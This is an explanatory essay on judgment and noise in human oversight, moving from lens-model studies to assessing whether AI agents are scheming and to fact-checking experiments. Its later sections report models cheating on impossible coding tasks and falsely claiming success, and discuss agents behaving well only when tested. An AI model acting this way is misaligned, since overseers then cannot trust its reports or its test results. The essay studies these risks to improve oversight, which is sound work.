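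Accuracy averaged 0.60 in tasks that gave people a chance to learn over repeated trials and 0.44 in the others. The difference remained after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for how predictable the tasks were. The lower figure is more relevant to most overseers, who get little feedback. Information about the task, meaning how strongly each cue is related to the outcome, helped people learn, but telling them only the outcomes did not measurably help.

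Kaufmann and colleagues included only studies in which people had no feedback or chance to learn, which left 31 studies covering 49 tasks. Accuracy ranged from about zero for the pathologists to 0.98 for psychology students who forecast sales, so an average is a poor guide to accuracy on a new task. They also corrected for faults in the studies, such as unreliable measurement of the outcomes, which has the same effect as an inaccurate answer key. The corrections raised the estimates of accuracy and its components, and reduced the differences between studies.

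Experts did no better than novices in the pooled tasks. Their average G was lower (0.68 compared with 0.83), but they tended to work on less predictable problems. After adjusting for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues.

### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from personality tests that scored each patient on 11 scales. He worked out from each clinician's verdicts how much weight that clinician gave to each scale, then used those weights as a model of the clinician to judge new patients. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, and they see noise as the only plausible explanation.

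The model uses only what the clinician already knew, but it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same scores. The clinician may answer differently when tired or still thinking about the previous patient. In terms of the lens model, it keeps the judge's G and sets R_s to 1, so its accuracy is G × R_e. This averaged 0.64 in the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, compared with 0.55 for the judges.

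The billing company could build such a model without an answer key, using only a list of cues and a few hundred of the senior engineer's past verdicts. It would still need an answer key to find out how good the model was. The model would also reproduce any mistake the engineer makes regularly.

A judge can beat her own model if she notices enough that the formula misses. In the worked example, inconsistency lowers her accuracy by 0.128 and the second half of the equation adds 0.36 × C, so C would have to be about 0.36 or higher to make up the loss. Experts' average C was 0.17. Putting the experts' averages into the equation gives an accuracy of 0.48 for the expert and 0.50 for the model. This calculation is rough, because an average of products differs from a product of averages, but it suggests that a model has a much smaller advantage over an expert than over a typical judge. Karelaia and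 Hogarth also found that models had a smaller advantage over people with more expertise and over people who had to find the cues for themselves.

The weights in a linear model often matter less than one might expect. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) defended *improper* models, whose weights are equal, intuitive or random. An earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reviewed cases in which formulas with random weights beat both judges and models of judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

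A small calculation shows why. Suppose that two unrelated cues, measured on the same scale, should have weights of 2 and 1, and someone gives both a weight of 1. The correlation between the correct formula and the crude one is

G = (2×1 + 1×1) / (√(2²+1²) × √(1²+1²)) = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95

If R_e is 0.8, the crude formula has an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.51 for the reviewer. When cues tend to rise and fall together, the loss from crude weights is usually even smaller. But someone still has to choose the cues and know which way each one points, and the reviewer who doesn't know about the yen would leave currency off the list.

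### Clinicians against formulas

Models of judges imitate people, whereas a statistical formula takes its weights from known outcomes. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists. Both predicted outcomes such as how students would perform or whether patients would become violent. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

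*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a much larger review of studies of human health and behavior. It found that formulas were, on average, about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Kahneman and Klein count 136 studies, of which 63 favored the formula, 65 showed no difference and 8 favored the clinician. Even a tie can be a reason to use the formula, since it is usually cheaper and faster.

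Kahneman and Klein point out that people usually find a strong, simple cue if they have enough experience and quick feedback, so these results do not mean that clinicians overlook obvious signs. The tasks in these studies mostly had weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong. The formulas still did better than the clinicians because statistics can detect a weak cue that a person would miss, and a formula uses that cue every time. Formulas also do better where the cues are almost perfect, because people's attention lapses. Automatic trains at airports are an example.

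Kahneman and Klein say that building a formula requires not only a list of cues but also a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar past cases, enough benefit to justify the work, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Lenders can meet these requirements because they eventually learn who repaid, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers. The billing company can perhaps meet them for overpayments, but not for store credit. A new version of the agent may also make different mistakes, leaving the formula out of date.

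### Rare facts that a formula omits

Defenders of expert judgment reply that an expert will notice a decisive fact that is too rare to be in any formula. In Meehl's own example, now standard, a formula may correctly predict each week that a man will go to the movies, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, a code reviewer might know that a payment network is closing next week, which a formula fitted to last year's changes could not include.

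The reply is right about the individual case. But it also implies that people with extra information should often beat formulas, and they did not in the comparisons Meehl reviewed. The lens model studies give more direct evidence, because a judge who picks up valid facts outside the formula will have a positive C. On average, C was only 0.05. It rose to 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when researchers supplied them, and to 0.17 for experts. People seem to notice things that the formulas leave out, but in most of these tasks the gain was too small to make up for their inconsistency.

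One reason may be that people treat too many cases as broken legs. Suppose a formula gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 changes, and three of its 20 errors are each due to an unusual, decisive fact. The reviewer corrects all three, but she also overrules the formula on 12 ordinary changes, ten of which it had judged correctly. In total she fixes five errors and introduces ten, so accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. If she had overruled the formula only on the three unusual changes, accuracy would have risen to 83%.

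The averages are also a poor guide to disasters. A correlation gives no extra weight to the one change in a thousand that empties the company's bank account, and most of the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed were in psychology and medicine, where the errors didn't come from a system that might be hiding them. An overseer of AI may need to catch a case unlike any before it. The company could let her overrule the formula only if she names the unusual fact, and track how often she is right.

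### Bias, information and noise in forecasts

The lens model has no term for bias. If the reviewer's risk ratings all went up by 20 points, their correlation with the truth would stay the same. The model also requires researchers to know which cues she used. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems with a model that needs only people's forecasts and the actual outcomes.

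They explain it with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. Without any information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this variation is useful because it reflects the actual result. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before any toss, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first will also switch between 0% and 50%, but that variation is pure noise.

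For real events, the model imagines a running total of all the signals for and against. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal reading of that total, and the three components are

bias = average reading − average true total

information = covariance of the reading with the true total

noise = variance of the reading − information

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Because the true total has a variance of 1, information ranges from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything.

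Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The researchers used forecasts from 30 days before each answer became known and scored them by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

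Some forecasters had a tutorial in probability, and some worked in teams whose members could see and dispute one another's forecasts. The organizers also put the best 2% of each year's forecasters into elite teams, known as superforecasters. The researchers used the Shapley value to divide each improvement among the three components. The middle rows give the reduction in error as a percentage of the comparison group's expected score:

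| | Training (individuals) | Teams (trained people) | Elite teams, against trained teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.08 |
| From less noise | 6.2% | 8.1% | 16.9% |
| From less bias | 0.8% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| From more information | 0.0% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Noise as a share of the improvement | 89% | 45% | 51% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement. This was most surprising for training, which was designed to correct biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. The figures for elite teams are harder to interpret because their members had earned their places rather than being randomly assigned. The estimated probability that these teams were less biased than ordinary trained teams was only 73%.

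The researchers used the same method to estimate that removing all noise would cut the forecasters' error by roughly 50%, removing all bias would cut it by about 25%, and supplying all the missing information would eliminate the rest.

Those proportions probably don't carry over to code review. Full information about an event 30 days away includes news that nobody could have had, whereas a fault in the refund code is already there to find. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, although many psychologists would call it a bias, and it may misclassify systematic errors as noise if it doesn't describe them. Satopää and colleagues found that the model recovered the true values reasonably well on simulated data, but they could not completely rule out such misclassification.

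### When to trust an expert's intuition

Noise and bias would matter less if experts could tell which of their own judgments were sound. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached this problem from opposite sides. Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment. When he interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would succeed, even though the results showed his assessments were almost worthless. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out, and acted on it if they saw no problem.

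Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether it did. Nurses in one neonatal unit could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Practice can't teach a trader to predict the price of a single stock from public information, because the price already reflects that information.

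People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of a physician in the early twentieth century who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A code reviewer could make a milder version of this mistake. If she sends back every change written in an unfamiliar style, and the programmers always rewrite them, she may take each rewrite as proof that the original was faulty.

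Experts can meet the conditions for one part of their job and fail them for another, which Kahneman and Klein call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. The senior engineer has probably seen hundreds of rounding errors and learned of customer complaints about them within days. If she has never knowingly seen an agent deliberately hide a flaw, her intuition about sabotage deserves much less trust, even if she has had a long career.

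An overseer's confidence doesn't show where her competence ends. People feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive, and an untrained hunch feels much like a skilled one. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the expert's history of learning it. They accept that experts can be good at noticing abnormal situations, and that people in fields with clear feedback, such as weather forecasting, often know the limits of their competence.

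### Finding the right remedy

The billing company can roughly divide the reviewer's own errors into noise and mistakes she repeats. With both tools, she judges 80 of 100 changes correctly. Several months later, the company shows her the same changes again, mixed in with new ones. Suppose she again gets 80 of the original 100 right, but reverses her verdict on 16. One of the two verdicts on each of those 16 must be wrong, so eight of her 20 mistakes in each round are on changes she judged correctly the other time. Those eight are noise, and she made the other 12 mistakes both times. If she remembers some of the changes, she will look more consistent than she is, and eight will underestimate the noise.

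To reduce noise, the company can average several reviewers' ratings or replace part of the review with a formula. Averaging is the more limited method. *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) found that simple averages of forecasts improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome, also reduced bias and drew out more information. In its slides on the model (2023), the business school INSEAD also recommends *noise audits*, in which several people in an organization judge the same cases separately and the organization measures how much their answers differ. A noise audit needs no answer key, because two people who contradict each other cannot both be right.

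If 10 of the 12 repeated mistakes are approvals of faulty changes, and they are spread across every kind of change, she is probably too lenient, and the company can correct for that. It could ask her for the probability that each change is faulty and block changes at 20% instead of 50%, though the lower threshold would also block more sound changes. The tournament forecasters had a similar bias. Most groups overestimated the probability of departures from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time, and an organizer could have adjusted their forecasts downward.

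If nearly all ten faulty changes involve foreign currencies, a lower threshold won't help much. She gives these changes the same low probability as the sound ones, so the company can't block them without blocking many others. Either she needs to learn what makes currencies risky, or the company has to send those changes to the senior engineer. The lens model studies suggest that training should tell her which cues matter and how much, not just whether each verdict was right.

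Training works only if someone knows what the reviewer is missing. Klein's *premortem* may help identify it. Before a team goes ahead with a plan, its members imagine that it has already failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. The reviewer and her colleagues could do the same for the refund code, and a colleague who has worked in Japan might list the yen as a cause of the failure.

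## Judging work that has no answer key

The billing company can correct its reviewer because someone eventually learns which of her verdicts were right, such as when a customer in Japan complains or the senior engineer spots the fault. But for some work, experts with the same material disagree, and no later result settles the question in time. This can happen when they have to decide whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI model is safe.

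Experts can disagree more than their rate of agreement suggests. Leike was encouraged that two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, add that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated its review. Both figures can be true because committees reject most papers. Suppose two committees each accept 22 of the same 100 papers, but only 11 papers are accepted by both. They agree on 78 papers, yet each has rejected half of what the other accepted. If they had picked their 22 papers at random, they would have agreed on about 66 of the 100.

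### Why nobody can check a safety assessment directly

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on, from *fuzzy* tasks, which do not. A mathematical proof is crisp. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down a rule for recognizing one. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when people's judgment of it is also systematically flawed.

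Their main example is the *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that a new AI agent is not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. A company can't check this estimate by releasing the agent where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to test something else, such as whether the agent is honest in artificial situations or whether a safety technique works on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge, without a test that can settle the question, how much the results reveal about the new agent.

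Whole fields have made such decisions badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Physics recovered because researchers could keep testing the idea and their mistake did little harm in the meantime. If an assessment wrongly clears a scheming agent, the first evidence of the mistake may be the disaster the assessment was meant to prevent.

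Dividing the assessment into smaller questions still leaves fuzzy ones about how relevant each experiment is, which cross-examination cannot settle. The answers are also hard to combine. In debate, they are usually treated as steps in a logical argument, but here they are probabilities that may depend on one another.

### Ten favorable studies and one assumption

Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the new agent is scheming, then reads ten studies that all find no sign of it. An agent that isn't scheming would pass every study, and a scheming agent would pass each one half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. After ten passes, the probability that the agent is scheming is

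(0.2 × 1/1024) / (0.2 × 1/1024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose every study assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, and that this assumption has a 90% chance of being true. If it is false, a scheming agent recognizes the tests and passes them all. The chance of a scheming agent passing all ten becomes

0.9 × 1/1024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the agent is scheming becomes

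(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%

That is about a hundred times higher, even though the researchers made no mistake in any single study.

| Favorable studies | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

After the tenth study, 90 more of the same kind would add almost nothing. A single study that did not rely on the assumption would halve the 2.5%. Evidence that raised confidence in the assumption from 90% to 99% would cut the 2.5% to about 0.3%.

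In Bowkis and colleagues' version, ten AI-written papers all rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. The researchers expect such overlaps to be more common when AIs do the research, because copies of a model share their training and so tend to make the same mistakes. The human reviewers may share a blind spot too. Comparing the papers two at a time will not reveal every overlap. For example, if someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match, any two of those three facts are unrelated, but together they determine the third.

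A commenter discussing the paper by Bowkis and colleagues raised a costly precedent from finance. Before 2008, analysts priced bundles of loans with a formula for how likely borrowers were to default together. They estimated that likelihood from years in which house prices only rose. Each model fitted its data, but all of them failed when prices fell. More careful arithmetic would not have helped, because the data included no period of falling prices.

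Another commenter expects less overconfidence than Bowkis and colleagues fear, because readers will know that some AI-written research is bad without knowing which, and so will give all of it less weight. A million AI papers might then move opinion only as much as a few thousand human ones, and the main loss would be wasted effort.

Whether the discount works depends on how readers apply it. Suppose the assessor treats each favorable study as dividing the odds of scheming by 1.3, when she would have divided them by 2 for a study she trusted. Ten studies bring the probability to 1.8%, close to the correct 2.5%. Thirty bring it to about 0.01%, while the correct figure hardly changes. She needs to limit how far the whole group of studies can lower her estimate, because AIs can produce studies fast enough to overwhelm a discount on each one.

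Relying on fewer studies would make shared assumptions easier to trace. An AI could select the most important papers, but the overseer would depend on its selection. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent run a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Researchers could score these by how well another agent predicts the original conclusions from them. The new studies would probably share any assumption behind all the original work, but a person would at least have time to look for it.

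### How training for approval hides mistakes

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose 100 AI-written papers contain 20 serious errors. Ten are errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time, such as a mislabeled graph, and the other ten are errors they catch 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to check for it.

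Reviewers catch ten of the 20 errors. Training then penalizes what they catch, so errors of the first kind fall from ten to one, while errors of the second kind fall only from ten to nine. Ten errors remain, and reviewers miss more than 80% of them. The error rate has halved, but it seems to reviewers to have fallen by four fifths because they now catch only about two errors. The research has improved, but their confidence in it has probably grown too much. Training can also make the work worse, as it did when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge without a critic.

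Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests as early signs. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates do not carry over to ordinary work, because the tasks left no honest way to succeed. The developers caught the behavior here, but the worry is that models could behave similarly on tasks where nobody can tell.

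Kirgis and colleagues found almost the opposite when they gave agents real research questions. They read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with bold claims and dropped them when experiments failed. The agents' papers were still poor, more because of poor judgment than dishonesty. This fits the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, which doesn't assume that the AI intends to deceive anyone.

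### Which research people can evaluate

Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, because he thinks people can evaluate much of AI safety research. He sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and what its results mean. These questions are fuzzier, but people can keep correcting their answers through experiments and mathematics. In *conceptual research*, which includes much of philosophy and forecasting of the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

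The categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on how deep it is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith counts it as normal science. He also counts a lot of safety research as normal science, such as experiments on whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims. A safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

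AI already does well on work whose results can be measured. The AI developer Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce failures such as deception in a model. The agents' best method closed more of the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect score than experienced researchers' ideas did. It also held up in a separate audit of the model's behavior and on a model 4.5 times as large. These results are good reasons to believe the method works, but someone still has to judge whether the scores capture what matters about deception.

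In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes an experiment that all three worked on with Kirgis and colleagues. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers they wrote were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader complained that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no signal could work.

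Two papers are too few to establish that a gap is growing, and the graders knew an AI had written them. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. The agents had AI-written reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The reviews listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

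Carlsmith thinks the measurable work can help with the rest. Agents that are good at experiments could run thousands of them to test oversight methods, including methods people would later use to judge conceptual research. An overseer can also examine how an AI produced its work. A detective believes a long, consistent alibi partly because most people couldn't invent one, so the same alibi would be weaker evidence from a much more capable suspect. Researchers could similarly train an AI on easy problems, see whether it stays reliable on harder ones they can still check, and use the trend to decide how far to trust it on problems they can't check. A scheming AI could spoil this evidence by behaving well only when it expected to be checked.

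### Dividing the work and improving the judges

Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that condition may be too weak. Suppose an expert judges a whole safety assessment correctly 60% of the time, and she splits it into five questions, each of which she answers correctly 90% of the time. If one wrong answer invalidates the conclusion and her errors are independent, she gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Splitting the assessment hasn't helped her, even though each question is much easier than the whole. At 95% per question, she would get all five right 77% of the time. She could also do better with an argument that still holds if one answer is wrong, such as one based on several lines of evidence that do not share an assumption.

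Human judgment can also be improved. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training judges carefully, having AIs point out the most important decisions, and using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer separately, see one another's reasons and answer again. They expect these methods to fall short because human judgment is limited. Combining judgments reduces random errors but not mistakes that all the judges share. Training needs feedback, and nobody has had the repeated, clear feedback on scheming AIs that Kahneman and Klein require before trusting an expert's intuition.

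Judges could instead practice on similar problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest getting these from sandwiching, where experts supply the answer key, or from research finished after an AI's training data ends, which neither the AI nor the judges have seen. Carlsmith adds that researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find mistakes they had missed. Philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they disagree about its conclusion, so even philosophy can have a partial answer key.

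### What people want and who decides

Questions about values need separate treatment because people can disagree about them without anyone being mistaken. Two reviewers who disagree about whether the code overpays cannot both be right, but two who disagree about whether store credit is a fair refund may care about different things. A commenter raised this problem when Sampura Research (2026), a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded to build better judges of AI behavior, announced plans to rank judges on a leaderboard. The commenter asked how it would score cases such as cultural bias or dependence on AI companions, where reasonable people could disagree about the verdict.

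Some researchers on human–AI oversight have argued that people are, by definition, more accurate than any AI about human values. Something counts as a human value only if people hold it, they reason, so an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions can't be in line with human values. Someone who is hurried or badly informed can still be wrong about what she values and what it implies. To write a set of rules to govern an AI, they suggest that selected people discuss a series of questions and that the AI turn their answers into a draft. The people would then criticize the draft, and the AI could object where their criticisms contradicted each other.

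A critic in the same exchange agreed that human values come from people but doubted that better discussion would make people accurate about them. People's conclusions can change with the books they happen to read or the way someone frames an argument, so it is unclear what the accurate answer would be. The critic would rather have AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. The critic also pointed out that a committee is a physical system whose verdict a sufficiently capable AI could predict. An accurate prediction would make the committee's meeting unnecessary. Holding the meeting might even be harmful, because an AI could manipulate real people more easily than a prediction built into its own reasoning.

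The objection is strong if the committee exists only to supply information. Suppose an AI can predict with 98% accuracy whether the billing company's owners would approve a refund policy. For most purposes, asking them each time would then add little information. But knowing what people want does not give anyone the authority to decide for them. A lawyer may know how a client would divide her estate, but still cannot sign the will for her. The client may change her mind when she sees the document, and she is entitled to refuse without a good reason.

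The owners also have a practical reason to keep their authority. They can test the 98% figure only by continuing to make some decisions themselves, and the AI's record on old policies may not hold for a new kind of question. If the AI only predicts their approval, its prediction is also the only evidence of whether they approved. Manipulation is a real risk, but the owners can reduce it by hearing from people who oppose the AI's proposal. So the company can use predictions to prepare a decision about store credit, or to make small decisions that the owners can reverse, while someone accountable keeps the final say on the policy.

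### Recognizing such a task and measuring what remains

An overseer can look for two signs that a task has no usable answer key. One is that experts still disagree after they have had the same material and enough time, and cannot agree on what result would settle the question. The other is that waiting for such a result would take too long or be too dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that a lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. The company can get safe feedback on the refund code by trying it on a few small orders, but it cannot safely release an agent that might be scheming to see what it does.

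A task can also look impossible to check only because nobody has done it well enough yet. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research task to 12 models from a three-year period. The earliest attempts were too far from correct for an automatic check to grade, but later ones could be checked.

Some parts of a task with no answer key may still be measurable. An engineer who tests self-driving and other physical systems replied to Bowkis and colleagues that testers can list the situations that matter, measure how many they have covered, and add a check for each failure they find. On this view, only part of the assessment is hard to measure, mostly where a system behaves differently because someone is testing it. But the list may omit an important situation, and covering everything on it does not show that the tests are relevant.

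A noise audit works here too, because it measures how much graders agree with each other and needs no answer key. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts used shared criteria to grade 280 AI-produced pieces of social science research, without knowing which version of the system had made them. Their agreement averaged 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though they could still have made the same mistake.

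A shared tool can create agreement among judges. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a conference submission that its original reviewers had rated 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who all read the same AI-written critique of it gave 5, 5, 5 and 6. The critique may have corrected the extreme views, or it may have pulled everyone toward its own view. One submission isn't enough to tell which happened, and without an answer key, many more might not be either. The paper proposes keeping such disagreements visible and letting the person who chairs the review decide. The possibility that a shared critique sways everyone is another reason to record each judge's verdict before showing anyone the AI's critique.

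Experts who cannot give the right answer can sometimes rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama use such verdicts to estimate an AI's accuracy. If each question has K options and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones, then

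accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of the AI's answers that experts ruled out

With four options, if experts ruled out the AI's answer on 10 questions in 100, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. At this accuracy, the estimate needs almost four times as many questions to be as precise as an ordinary estimate. This method helps when no expert knows the whole answer but each is reliable about a part. It does not help when no expert can reliably rule out any of the answers, which may be true of a question such as whether an agent is scheming.

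Planting errors in papers tests reviewers more directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of mistake reviewers miss and which review methods catch them. The collection must also contain sound papers, to test whether reviewers wrongly reject them. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents used a program to review their own drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Human experts rejected the papers too, but this agreement doesn't show that the program has good judgment, because a program that rejected everything would also have agreed with them.

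All these tests use problems whose answers somebody knows. A reviewer who finds 80% of the planted mistakes may find far fewer of the kind that nobody knew how to plant. A company deciding whether to release an agent can therefore treat the 80% as a probable upper limit. It can also calculate how much its conclusion depends on each shared assumption, and give the agent less freedom where the conclusion depends on an assumption the company cannot test.

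## A worked example from fact-checking, and why the test must be repeated

Fact-checking has a usable answer key because it is usually easier to settle whether a sentence is true than whether an agent is scheming. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) scored people, an AI and several combinations of the two on the same 1,918 sentences. When they repeated the test with more practiced people, some of the results reversed.

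### Five scores on the same sentences

The Google DeepMind researchers took the sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

The AI was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with this verdict. If 20 of 33 usable attempts ended in a verdict of "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

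The human raters were 475 online workers with no special skill in fact-checking, who could also search the web. Each sentence received 5.5 human ratings on average.

| Who decides | Correct | Share of the gap with the AI closed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% | 0% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% | 44% |
| The AI | 87.7% | 100% |
| The AI where confident, a vote of people elsewhere | 89.3% | 113% |
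| The AI where confident, a vote of people with AI-selected evidence elsewhere | 91.3% | 129% |

An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which would raise its share to 76%. The calculations below do not depend on that figure.

For the last two rows, people decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. Routing changes overall accuracy by

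change = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

which here is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points. Adding that to the AI's 87.7% gives 89.3%. The majority of people with evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280, so the gain becomes 280/1,918 × (84.5 − 60.5), or about 3.5 points. The total is 91.2%, which matches the reported 91.3% to within rounding.

Each step added something different. Voting added throughput, because several people spent time on each sentence, and it reduced noise. The AI added search and its own assessment of what it found. Routing used human judgment where the AI's was weakest, without giving anyone new material. The evidence also added search, but people could already search the web, so they probably gained a better selection of sources.

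Most of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that people never saw. The AI alone was wrong on about 236 sentences, and the best arrangement cut this to fewer than 170. About 125 of those were among the 1,638 sentences the AI was confident about. Even if people had correctly judged all 280 sentences they saw, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

These gains may be somewhat overestimated, for two reasons. The researchers chose the 62% threshold and measured its benefit on the same sentences, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. Routing by confidence may also work unusually well for fact-checking, since it added little on the mixed tasks Shi and colleagues tested.

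Practice might account for about half of the final two-point gain. The researchers opened the round with evidence to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had more experience than those in the first round. In a later test, practiced raters without any help brought the routed total to 90.3%. The estimate of half is rough, because the raters in the later test had practiced even more but gave fewer ratings per sentence.

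### Evidence without a verdict

A fairer test of the evidence came from ten separate groups, averaging about 70 people each, who worked over the same period. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the average scores of individuals on the 280 sentences:

| What people saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
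| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Quotations without a verdict helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people even more when it was right, but made them do much worse when it was wrong. People saw the same quotations with or without these additions, so the harm came from the reasoning and verdicts.

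When the AI's verdict is wrong, its quotations may still be useful, because the AI can find the right page and misread it. Someone who sees only the page can still read it correctly. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, so they could not tell how often the evidence was sound.

The AI's choice of quotations seems to have helped people more than its search results did. People who saw the search results without the quotations scored 68.7%, about the same as people with no help. Choosing quotations takes some judgment about what is relevant, so even with this form of help the overseer relies partly on the AI's judgment, though she draws the conclusion herself.

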